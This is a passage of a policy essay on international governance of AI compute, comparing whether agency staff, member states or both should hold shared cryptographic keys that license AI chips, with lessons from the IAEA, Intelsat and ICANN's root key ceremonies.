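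Two other proposals rely on scrutiny. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on AI development. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes an independent body that would ask AI companies who controls their most advanced systems and announce whether the answers held up. The body would have no power to stop anything. It is modeled on a Swedish council of senior judges that comments on bills before parliament votes, which the government can overrule if it is willing to explain itself in public.

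| Proposal | Who checks the facts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Expert commission | Left open |
| *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | Vote-holders, using information about the run | Regulators, auditors or an international body |
| Scher and colleagues | International staff, plus American and Chinese inspectors | The United States and China, each with a veto |
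| Forethought | No permanent staff described | Member states, with 52 percent of votes for the United States |
| *Who Can Say No?* | Independent body | The companies, under public scrutiny |

### Experts and governments at the UN

The UN already separates experts from governments, though neither group has power over compute. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts began a three-year term on 12 February 2026 (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). They serve as individuals and summarize research for the Dialogue without prescribing policy.

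This is close to the buffer that Ho and colleagues wanted, but they gave reasons to expect less of it than of their model, the UN's climate panel. A recent climate assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers. Research on the risks of advanced AI is much thinner, so politics can more easily influence the conclusions. The AI panel also depends on what others disclose. According to *Who Can Say No?*, it has noted that no single organization or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern.

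On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). But he is stepping down after ten years, as Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues note in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026), so the work will fall to his successor. One candidate called in September for regulating AI like nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

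The UN also has competition. Mills reports that China launched its own organization for AI cooperation in July 2026 with 29 signatories. If rival groups of states each set up a compute authority, a country that disliked one authority's decisions might be able to join another one.

### The case for staff alone

Staff can act much faster than a board. Suppose a model halfway through training proves unexpectedly good at breaking into computer networks. Staff with the keys could refuse the next license within hours. A board that met about five times a year, like the IAEA's, might not discuss the case until the run had finished. Scher and colleagues seem to recognize this problem. They designed their treaty around two superpowers, but they let the Director-General tighten the compute limits immediately when waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves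 it.

Staff could also treat similar cases alike by publishing a test, applying it to every developer and giving reasons when they departed from it. A board has to assemble a majority for each decision, and its members' other interests change between meetings. This is why the IAEA's Board treated Iran's breaches differently in 2003 and 2005 on much the same evidence.

Staff custody is attractive mainly because it distances decisions from the rivalry between states. An American representative who votes on a Chinese training run is judging a competitor, and has reason to refuse the run even if it is safe. When an American company applies, the same representative has reason to overlook danger. An engineer on a fixed salary who can't take instructions from either government has less to gain from either mistake.

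This reasoning dates from the start of the nuclear age. Ho and colleagues mention the Atomic Development Authority, which an American committee proposed in 1946. It would have owned the world's uranium and run the most dangerous plants. The committee wanted to take these plants out of national hands because it thought inspectors could never keep up with rival countries that ran their own. The Soviet Union rejected the version that the United States brought to the UN, which would have removed the veto over punishments while letting the United States keep its bombs until the system was working.

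Governments would have similar objections today. Unelected officials would control something that armies and economies depend on. If a country's banks and hospitals ran on licensed chips, a hostile or blackmailed Director-General could threaten to shut them down, and no government would have a vote on it.

A defender of staff control could reply that the keys would only let staff permit or refuse use of the chips, not use the chips themselves or tell owners what to compute. The charter could also require staff to renew ordinary licenses automatically, leaving them discretion only over very large training runs. The defender could add that voters already accept unelected central bankers setting interest rates.

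This reply is convincing for ordinary licenses but weaker for the large runs that matter most. AI changes so quickly that staff would have to keep rewriting their test, which would make them lawmakers as well as administrators. The comparison with central banks also fails, because a parliament can change a central bank's mandate with a new law. The IAEA's members have been trying to enlarge its Board since 1999 and still haven't succeeded. If a compute authority's charter were as hard to amend, states would have few ways to correct its staff short of leaving the authority or seizing the keys.

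The machine that signs licenses has to be somewhere, and the host country's government could quite easily send soldiers to the building. Staff custody therefore depends on continued restraint by at least one state, even if the charter gives states no role.

### The case for states alone

The first argument for state control is consent. A country refused a large training run could lose billions of dollars or its lead over a rival. Its government is more likely to accept a refusal from a board on which it has a vote, and citizens of a democracy can remove a government that votes badly. The authority would also need states for enforcement that can't be done with the keys, such as catching smugglers and finding factories that make unlicensed chips. Governments have more reason to help enforce a decision they took part in.

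States may also restrain each other. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a project run by one country partly because each member will fear domination by the others and insist on safeguards. On this view, rivalry makes an American representative unfair to a Chinese company but also hard to fool. China would scrutinize American training runs just as closely, and neither country would have to trust an international official who might miss something.

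A board may make few decisions if every member can block them. Suppose each state would approve a safe training run 95 percent of the time, and their objections are independent. Two states with vetoes would approve about 90 percent of safe runs, nine about 63 percent, and 35 about 17 percent. Real governments' objections are not independent, but adding vetoes still makes refusal more likely.

If only two states hold vetoes, bargaining may be a worse problem than deadlock. The United States and China could agree to approve each other's dangerous runs. Both would be obeying the treaty, but their rivalry would no longer protect anyone else. A larger board would make such a deal harder, though an outside power could still buy some of its votes.

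States have found ways around deadlock before, as in Intelsat, an organization that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5 percent, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. If members could not agree within 60 days on certain matters, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

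Intelsat's rule broke deadlocks by ensuring that the leading state would usually win in the end. That was tolerable for telephone calls but is less reassuring for compute keys, because governments are among the actors most likely to misuse advanced AI. For example, a president may be the one seizing power in the coups that Forethought describes.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a license to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting them down for everyone, and the models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Rasser blames the lack of a trusted process for evaluating models and the lack of milder remedies. The order applied to models, not chips, but it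 shows that one government's decision can already cut off users in other countries who have no say in it.

A defender of state custody could reply that this was one state acting alone, and that a board would have forced it to persuade others. How much a board would constrain a single state would depend on how the votes were divided. Under Forethought's plan, releasing a model would require two-thirds of the vote, which no proposal could reach without the United States. The United States could therefore block the public release of any new model by itself.

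State custody would also need staff, because engineers would have to run the signing machine. If each state brought its own engineers, as Scher and colleagues propose for inspectors, the United States and China could check each other's work, but most other members would have to trust them.

### Who would get the technology seats?

A board of states needs a rule for choosing its members. A compute authority could reserve some seats for the most advanced states, as the IAEA does with 13 of its 35 board seats, but which states got them would depend heavily on how the authority measured advancement.

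It could count the AI chips in each country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in its database and China about 15 percent. The database covered only a fraction of the world's total, and companies have built much more since. Counting chips by location would also help countries that host data centers for foreign companies, such as the United Arab Emirates, even if those companies make decisions about the chips elsewhere. But it would give governments a reason to declare chips they might otherwise hide.

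A second approach would reward the countries that supply the chips, much as the IAEA's Statute rewards producers of uranium. Forethought does this by making the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany founding members. Taiwan is the obvious candidate because its company TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims Taiwan and would object to its having a seat. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founders to make Chinese participation more likely. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without joining, as it already does with the IAEA. Taiwan would then have no vote on how others used AI hardware, even though it has perhaps the most leverage over that hardware.

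The authority could instead assign seats based on where the leading developers are, which would favor the United States and China and almost nobody else. Scher and colleagues counted the people credited on six prominent models from 2024 and 2025. American companies accounted for 2,164 and Chinese companies for 544. The count left out companies that don't publish lists of contributors, including Anthropic. They put the best Chinese company about six months behind the American leaders, and the next country probably a couple of years behind that. Under the IAEA's formula, most technology seats would therefore go to countries far from the frontier.

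| Measure | States it favors | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Installed compute | The United States, then China and countries that host large data centers | Location doesn't show who controls the chips |
| Chip supply chain | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United States | Taiwan could not easily take its seat |
| Leading developers | The United States and China | Few other countries are close |

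Only the United States does well on all three measures. China would probably resist a measure based on the chip supply chain, since American allies dominate that chain. Those allies would insist on the measure because they have much weaker claims under the other two.

States would also fight over the details. Scher and colleagues list employee numbers for ten large hardware companies. Ranking countries by those figures would put South Korea first, with 310,000, because Samsung also makes phones and televisions. Taiwan would come fourth, with TSMC's 84,000. Intelsat had to settle a dispute of this kind when it based votes on international telephone traffic. Its formula also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometers, which raised the American share because of places like Hawaii and Guam.

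### Should the most advanced states judge themselves?

Any of these measures would give seats to the countries that most need restraining. The IAEA partly avoids this problem because the NPT lets five nuclear powers keep their weapons, so the IAEA's Board mostly judges other states. None of the Board's six findings of non-compliance concerned one of the five. A compute authority would have to judge its most powerful members from the beginning, because their companies would request the largest runs.

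The usual reply is that these states won't join without seats, and that an authority they stayed out of would control very little. Scher and colleagues make this argument for both the United States and China. If only one of them accepted limits, the other would soon take the lead.

Intelsat offers some hope that a leading state will accept a temporary advantage in place of a permanent one. The United States could have built a satellite system alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and they were more likely to welcome a shared system. The United States quickly got a majority of the votes by promising to renegotiate later. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped its share at 40 percent.

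The precedent is limited because the Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival system, whereas a compute authority would need both main competitors as members. Forethought's AGI plan also calls for permanent arrangements later, but sets the deadline at five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. By then the leading state might need its partners much less, so the partners would do better to agree on the reduction before AGI arrives.

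Barring states from voting on their own companies' applications would help, but only on a fairly large board. On a board of two, it would leave the decision to the applicant's main rival.

States without advanced technology would object to the whole approach. *lit review of some international organisations*, a forum post on voting rules, notes that developing countries campaigned against weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s. At the Barbados summit, participants proposed giving every country access to a basic level of computing power through regional pools of chips. Elected seats would give developing countries a voice, as they do at the IAEA. But a government that wants more chips may see a compute authority mainly as a way for rich countries to keep others behind.

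### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Many plans for AI borrow from nuclear agreements. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), for example, drew on the NPT and noted that Guterres had supported an AI body similar to the IAEA. But in an interview for RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that AI was too complex for anyone to govern what was happening in Russia, China and the United States together. He preferred to work with the leading companies on minimum guarantees, as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's nuclear company.

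Inspections are harder to negotiate for AI than for nuclear weapons because private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. But this difference may not change who should hold the keys. Grossi's own example shows that the IAEA already deals with companies and that states take responsibility for them. The larger danger is that governments will know less than the companies they represent, so their votes may simply reflect what those companies tell them.

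A more serious difference is that anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it, whereas each new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium. Compute keys could control how developers train a model and perhaps where they run it, but they could not recall a copy on unlicensed chips. Training itself may also become harder to control. Ansari reports that startups have used computers on different continents to train models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If such methods keep improving, within a decade governments might no longer be able to detect large training runs. Ansari also cites a critic, Mueller, who regards AI compute as "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general.

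A supporter of compute keys could answer that the best models still need thousands of specialized chips from a few suppliers. That is a good reason to try licensing now, but it also means the keys might become much less useful while states are still negotiating who should hold them.

The IAEA also has an agreed threshold, called a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. Experts have argued that the figure is too high, but the physics behind it doesn't change from year to year. AI has no equivalent threshold. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, while Forethought would require permission only above 10<sup>27</sup>, a thousand times more. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so it would be illegal under the first plan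 and far too small to need permission under the second.

Any such number also goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match today's 10<sup>24</sup>-operation model with 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Their draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Running at half speed, the largest of these would need about four years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations but only two weeks for 10<sup>22</sup>. This is why they also want to ban research that makes training more efficient, a much more intrusive rule than anything the IAEA enforces.

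They would rather limit what models can do than how much compute is used to train them, but they concede that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. An IAEA inspector can weigh plutonium and leave the Board to decide what a shortage means, but an inspector assessing a proposed training run would have to estimate how dangerous the model might become, and that estimate would already settle much of the decision.

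## How would keys shared by staff and states work, and how could they fail?

An organization that didn't fully trust its staff or its member states could give each of them part of a key. Cryptographers have known how to do this since the 1970s, and the body that manages the internet's domain names has used a form of shared control since 2010. It is harder to decide which bodies must agree before the organization issues a license, and what happens to the chips while they disagree.

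### Splitting a key

Suppose eleven scientists want to lock a cabinet so that it opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) uses this puzzle to introduce a much simpler method, the threshold scheme, which gives each person one share no longer than the secret.

In the simplest version, any two people can recover the secret together. If the secret is 7, the organizer picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person a different point on it, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Two people can draw the line through their points and see where it crosses the axis. One person alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require three people, the organizer uses a parabola,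 which takes three points to determine, and higher thresholds use more complicated curves. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that every possible secret looks equally likely to anyone with too few shares.

The threshold also determines how many holders it takes to block a decision. If any k of n holders can use the key, then n − k + 1 can prevent its use by refusing. Shamir recommends setting n = 2k − 1, so that it takes as many holders to block the key's use as to use it. Three of five and 18 of 35 both fit this formula. On a 35-member board with a threshold of 18, the key would stay secret if 17 shares were stolen and usable if 17 were destroyed. A threshold of 24 gives more protection against theft, but then 12 members can block a decision by refusing, losing their shares or not answering.

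An organization that wanted both staff and states to approve would have to nest one scheme inside another. It could divide the key into two parts that are useless separately, then split one part among five staff officers, any three of whom could rebuild it, and the other among 35 states, any 24 of which could rebuild it. Giving all 40 holders equal shares and requiring 27 wouldn't work, because 27 states could then act without any staff. To let either body act alone, the organization would split the whole key twice, once among the officers and once among the states.

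With Shamir's scheme, a device has to combine the shares to rebuild the key, sign with it and then destroy the copy. Anyone who tampered with that device could keep the key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an alternative in which the chip counts valid signatures from different signers. Each government then keeps its own key, and nobody assembles a master key. The chip can also require more signatures for some actions than for others.

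Changes in the board's membership cause trouble under either method. With Shamir's scheme, the organization can issue new shares of the same secret, and the old shares won't work with the new ones. But any 24 people who kept shares from the same old set could still rebuild the key, so at least 12 of the 35 would have to destroy theirs. If the chips count signatures instead, they need an update listing the new members. Petrie's security blocks couldn't accept such an update, because their public key is part of the circuitry.

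Governments couldn't meet to sign billions of licenses a day. They would more likely share control of a top key and use it a few times a year to authorize the working key inside a signing machine. The internet's domain name system already uses a top key and working keys in this way.

### The domain name key ceremonies

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its top level, the root zone, lists the servers responsible for endings such as .com and .nl. Computers check that these records are genuine using digital signatures that trace back to a single root key. ICANN, a nonprofit based in California, manages that key through its IANA staff. The company Verisign signs the root zone with a working key. Four times a year, ICANN holds a "key ceremony" where it uses the root key to approve the working keys for the next three months.

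IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outside "crypto officers" to activate the device that contains the root key. None of the seven may be affiliated with ICANN or Verisign. Other outsiders hold seven shares of a recovery key that protects the backups, and any five shares are enough to rebuild it. Each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share. The smartcards that activate the device all have the same published PIN, 11223344, so security depends on who has the cards. The root key's signatures are valid for at most 21 days, and normally none can expire more than 180 days in the future.

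The crypto officers have less control than this suggests, because their smartcards stay in safe deposit boxes inside ICANN's facilities and the officers take home only the keys to the boxes. Two emergencies in 2020 showed how this arrangement works in practice.

On 11 February, the day before a ceremony, a safe failed to open while staff were upgrading a lock. According to Davies, in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*, drilling it open took about 20 hours over two days, partly because the drilling triggered the lock's defenses. Slides from IANA (2020) show concern that the outsiders would have to fly home before the work was done, leaving too few people to activate the key. The ceremony took place four days late.

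Two months later, the pandemic prevented the outsiders from traveling. The Register (2020) reported that ICANN's staff considered drilling open the deposit boxes but instead asked four of the officers to mail their box keys in tamper-evident bags. Four staff members stood in for the officers, who watched online. ICANN's board approved this plan, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, and the team signed nine months of material instead of three. Only 16 days before the ceremony, IANA had amended its policy to allow the extra signatures.

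The improvised ceremony worked, and the outsiders had agreed to it. But with a deadline approaching, the organization that had the building and the hardware could rewrite the rules and do the outsiders' part itself. One of the organizers wrote in an email discussion, *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, that trust was never supposed to depend on the key holders alone, because several safeguards overlapped. That is reasonable for domain names, where the outsiders mainly confirm that staff followed the procedure. But at a compute authority, staff who stood in for absent governments would be taking over those governments' political power.

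ICANN's key holders gain little by refusing to sign, so its ceremonies are better evidence about broken safes and canceled flights than about political deadlock. A closer model for states might be *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a US government diagram from 2008 that would have divided the root key itself among several organizations.

ICANN also prepares for decisions that might go wrong. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) says that ICANN replaced the root key in October 2026 as planned, despite reports of problems on some systems. The records of IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), held that August, show that staff had already signed separate sets of material for going ahead with the change, postponing it and reversing it. A compute authority could likewise sign licenses in advance for approval, refusal and no decision, so that its default rule didn't depend on getting everyone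 together in time.

### One request under four designs

The company in the earlier example has a license for training runs of up to 10<sup>27</sup> operations and wants to do one three times as large. Inspectors have found that its last run used 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and its license expires in 30 days. The company replies that it stayed within the limit because 0.25 × 10<sup>27</sup> of those operations were failed restarts, which it thinks the license doesn't count. The staff need three of five officers to sign, and the board needs 24 of 35 states.

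If both bodies must approve, the company has to convince each of them. If 26 governments accept its way of counting but the officers do not, the large run doesn't start, which is the safer result if the run is dangerous. But if the same rule applies to renewing the existing license, all the company's chips will stop after 30 days, including those doing ordinary work for hospitals or banks. Twelve governments could also threaten to let the license expire to win a concession on something unrelated.

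*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses the same danger in an arrangement where every major state must sign each update to the chips' rules. A state that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's. The paper proposes letting a smaller number of signers, such as a majority, extend the current rules while negotiations continue. In this example, an extension would keep the company's existing license working and block only the larger run. But a group of states could cheat by publicly approving stricter rules, then secretly extending the old ones for their own data centers. Signing hardware that put a serial number on every approval might prevent this, but nobody has worked out the details.

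If either body may approve, the company needs to convince only the friendlier one. If the officers refuse, it can ask the governments, so the inspectors' finding matters much less. Deadlock and accidental expiry also become much less likely. The design is therefore a poor choice for large training runs but a good one for ordinary computing, where a wrongful shutdown is the greater worry. *International Security Applications* suggests a version in which a license from any one of several major states would be enough, so all of them would have to agree before anyone's chips stopped.

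In a third design, staff would certify the facts and the board would decide whether to release the license, much as the IAEA separates findings from determinations. Staff could certify both totals, 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> with the restarts and 0.95 × 10<sup>27</sup> without them, and the board would decide which one applies under the license. If the board couldn't agree, the large run would wait, while staff renewed the existing license under standing instructions.

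The chip would still require two signatures, as it does when both bodies must approve. Staff who disliked a run could therefore block it by never issuing the certificate. To prevent this, the charter would have to require staff to certify the facts by a deadline, even when the facts were unfavorable or uncertain. If staff missed the deadline, an outside panel could examine the evidence and sign instead, provided the chips also accepted the panel's key.

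Staff could also be allowed to halt a run for a short time, after which the board would confirm or lift the halt. Suppose both bodies approve the large run, but halfway through, the model proves unexpectedly good at hacking. The staff refuse the next license and give the board 14 days to respond. The chips keep working until the current license runs out, which could take up to a week with weekly licenses or up to a day with daily ones.

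The board needs a way to renew the license without the officers, who could otherwise ignore its vote to lift the halt. The chips could accept signatures from 24 governments in place of the officers'. The charter also has to settle what happens if the board does nothing. If the halt ends unless 24 governments confirm it, 12 governments can end it by abstaining. Those 12 can instead make it permanent if the rule is that it continues until 24 vote to lift it. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty uses the first kind of rule, with emergency limits that lapse after 30 days. The charter would also have to stop staff from repeatedly halting the same run on the same evidence.

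A dispute over the inspectors' finding matters less under this design because the company loses at most two weeks if the staff are wrong and the board acts. But two weeks could still be expensive, and a rival's government might press the officers to impose a halt just before an important product launch.

### How much does a second approval help?

Illustrative arithmetic shows what an organization gains and loses by requiring both approvals. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the staff are captured and would approve an improper request, and a 10 percent chance that the board is. Suppose also that the staff wrongly refuse 5 percent of proper requests and the board 20 percent. These numbers are invented because no compute authority exists to measure.

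| Outcome | Both must approve | Either may approve |
|---|---|---|
| Improper request succeeds, if the two bodies' failures are independent | 0.5% | 14.5% |
| Improper request succeeds, with a 3% chance of one cause capturing both | 3.1% | 11.9% |
| Proper request fails | 24% | 1% |

If the failures are independent, the chance that both bodies are captured is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 percent, and the chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5 percent. On the same assumption, the chance that refusals block approval is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80, or 24 percent, when both bodies must approve, and 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 percent, when either approval is enough.

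It is optimistic to assume that the two bodies would fail independently, because a government that has its own citizens in senior staff posts may also be able to pay for votes on the board. The table's second row assumes a 3 percent chance that one cause captures both bodies, while keeping each body's total risk at 5 or 10 percent. Requiring both approvals then allows misuse about six times as often as it would if the bodies failed independently. Most of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so finding and removing it would help much more than making either body a little more honest on its own.

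Which rule is better also depends on how common improper requests are and how much harm they do. If one request in 100 is improper and the failures are independent, requiring both approvals is better only if a wrongly approved run does more than about 163 times as much harm as a wrongly refused one. With the shared cause, the figure rises to about 261. A training run that could help someone seize a government might well exceed that threshold, while a bank's weekly computing wouldn't. This favors requiring both approvals for the largest runs and a rule closer to accepting either approval for routine renewals.

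Most of the wrongful refusals come from the board. Eliminating the staff's wrongful refusals would reduce the failure rate for proper requests only from 24 to 20 percent, while eliminating the board's would reduce it to 5 percent. So limiting the staff to certifying facts wouldn't help applicants much unless the board also became more willing to approve requests.

Splitting a key within each body reduces the risk that one corrupt holder could misuse it. If each of the five staff officers had an independent 5 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that three or more were corrupt would be only about 0.12 percent. But the officers would have the same employer and perhaps the same director, who could replace all five. Threshold schemes protect an organization well against one thief or bribed engineer, but much less well against someone with authority over all the holders.

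### The IAEA's votes under other rules

The IAEA Board's record shows how much the voting threshold can matter. The table applies three other voting rules to the nine votes on North Korea, Iran and Syria described earlier. It leaves out Libya, where the Board acted without a vote, and several other resolutions on Iran passed between 2009 and 2024. Under the last rule, a resolution passes unless 27 of the 35 members object.

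| Resolution | In favor | 18 of 35 needed | 24 of 35 needed | Passes unless 27 object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, April 1993 | 28 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| North Korea, February 2003 | 31 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Iran, September 2005 | 22 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Iran, February 2006 | 27 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Syria, June 2011 | 17 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Iran, June 2025 | 19 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
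| Iran, November 2025 | 19 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Iran, June 2026 | 21 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Iran, September 2026 | 23 | Passes | Fails | Passes |

Eight of the nine resolutions would pass if they needed 18 yes votes, but only three would pass if they needed 24. All nine would pass if blocking them took 27 objections, even if every abstention and absence counted as an objection. The Syria resolution would then face the most objections, with 18.

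A compute authority with expiring licenses would reverse the effect of these thresholds. The IAEA Board votes to act against a state, so a high threshold protects the accused. If a board had to sign for a state's chips to keep running, a high threshold would instead help the state's accusers. With 24 signatures needed, 12 governments could let the license expire by refusing to sign. Every resolution in the table had at least 17 supporters, so in each case the supporters could have cut off the accused state's chips on their own.

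Because renewal would need 18 signatures, the supporters could have blocked it by refusing to sign in every case except Syria's. Even Syria would have kept its license only if all 18 of the other governments had signed, including the 11 that abstained and the one that did not vote. Abstaining helps the accused in a vote on punishment but hurts it in a vote on renewal, so a government would have no neutral option.

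Governments might have voted differently under another rule. The sponsors of the September 2026 resolution, for example, might have softened the text to win a 24th vote, and some governments that were willing to criticize Iran might have refused to switch off its computers. The Board can reach 24 votes on a contested case, as it did several times on Iran between 2009 and 2022. But all four resolutions in the table from 2025 and 2026 fell short of 24, so a compute authority that required 24 signatures could deadlock whenever its members were similarly divided.

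### What shares can't fix

Both approvals can also fail together if the staff and the board rely on the same false information, and no arrangement of signatures would prevent this. If the company in the example altered its records to show 0.9 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, honest staff could certify that figure and an honest board could release the license.

Such deception would be hard to rule out with current tools. Ansari points out that the European Union, the United States and Britain have relied on companies to report their own compute use, without an independent technical way to check. The counters on existing chips were built for debugging, and firmware can access them. Classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but researchers have not systematically tested them against owners trying to disguise their work.

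A company could also report truthfully and still evade the purpose of the limit. For example, it might train a small model to imitate a larger one, enlarge a model after its licensed training run, or make a finished model more capable by giving it more computing power when people use it.

Inspectors could reduce these risks by comparing evidence from different sources, such as electricity records, the chips' logs and the owner's cloud bills. Ansari also describes a proposal for chips to save occasional snapshots of a model during training. Inspectors would then repeat parts of the training on computers that both sides trust and check that the results match. Researchers still need to make this method secure and efficient. Ansari argues that the practical goal should be hardware that reveals tampering, since hardware that completely prevents tampering by a determined state may not be achievable.

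The government of the country where the equipment is located could also interfere with it. Both of ICANN's key facilities are in the United States. Davies notes that other locations might make ceremonies easier to hold in a crisis, but each extra site would cost money, give attackers another target and leave the equipment unattended for longer. If a compute authority's members kept their shares in their own capitals, the host government couldn't sign licenses just by raiding the headquarters, but it could still shut down the signing machine, and every license would then expire.

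Any government can also seize chips on its own territory. It might report some of them lost in transit and move them to a secret data center, where engineers could try to remove the restrictions. The authority could refuse to license the missing chips, but this would work only until the engineers succeeded.

*International Security Applications* uses a simple model to ask when a state would break an agreement in this way. Two rivals can keep the agreement, which is worth 1 to each, or race for dominance. Losing the race or causing a catastrophe is worth 0. A state gains by breaking the agreement first if

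W × (1 − c) × p > 1,

where W is the value of winning, c is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p is the first defector's chance of winning if it doesn't. If W is 1.5 and c is 10 percent, breaking the agreement pays only when p is above about 74 percent. If W is 2, a chance of 56 percent is enough.

Shared keys could make p larger. A state that had freed its own chips could refuse to renew everyone else's, and its rivals might need a long time to remove the restrictions from theirs. If states only checked each other's computing, without controlling the chips, they could all respond as soon as they detected a violation. *International Security Applications* therefore considers agreements based on checking alone likely to be more stable, if they adequately address the original risks. This is a serious objection to shared keys, and the main reply is that checking alone leaves every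 state with unrestricted chips, so the race could resume almost immediately if an agreement collapsed.

Staff can also influence a decision by how they present it. If a file gives governors only two options, approving the full run or refusing it, they may never consider approving half of it with inspectors present. An assessment of whether a model *could* help someone build a weapon may alarm governors more than an estimate of how much it would add to what people can already do. American analysts made a similar mistake when they studied Iraq's aluminum tubes.

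The board could let a small group of members, perhaps five, add an option or question that staff must address before the vote. It would also need to check that the license file it signed matched its decision, since governors can't read the file as they would a resolution. ICANN publishes the script, software, logs and video from its key ceremonies, which lets outsiders look for such a mismatch. A compute authority could publish its signing software and the general terms of each license, but smaller governments would still depend on the staff's summary of any secret technical evidence, even if they held a share of the key.
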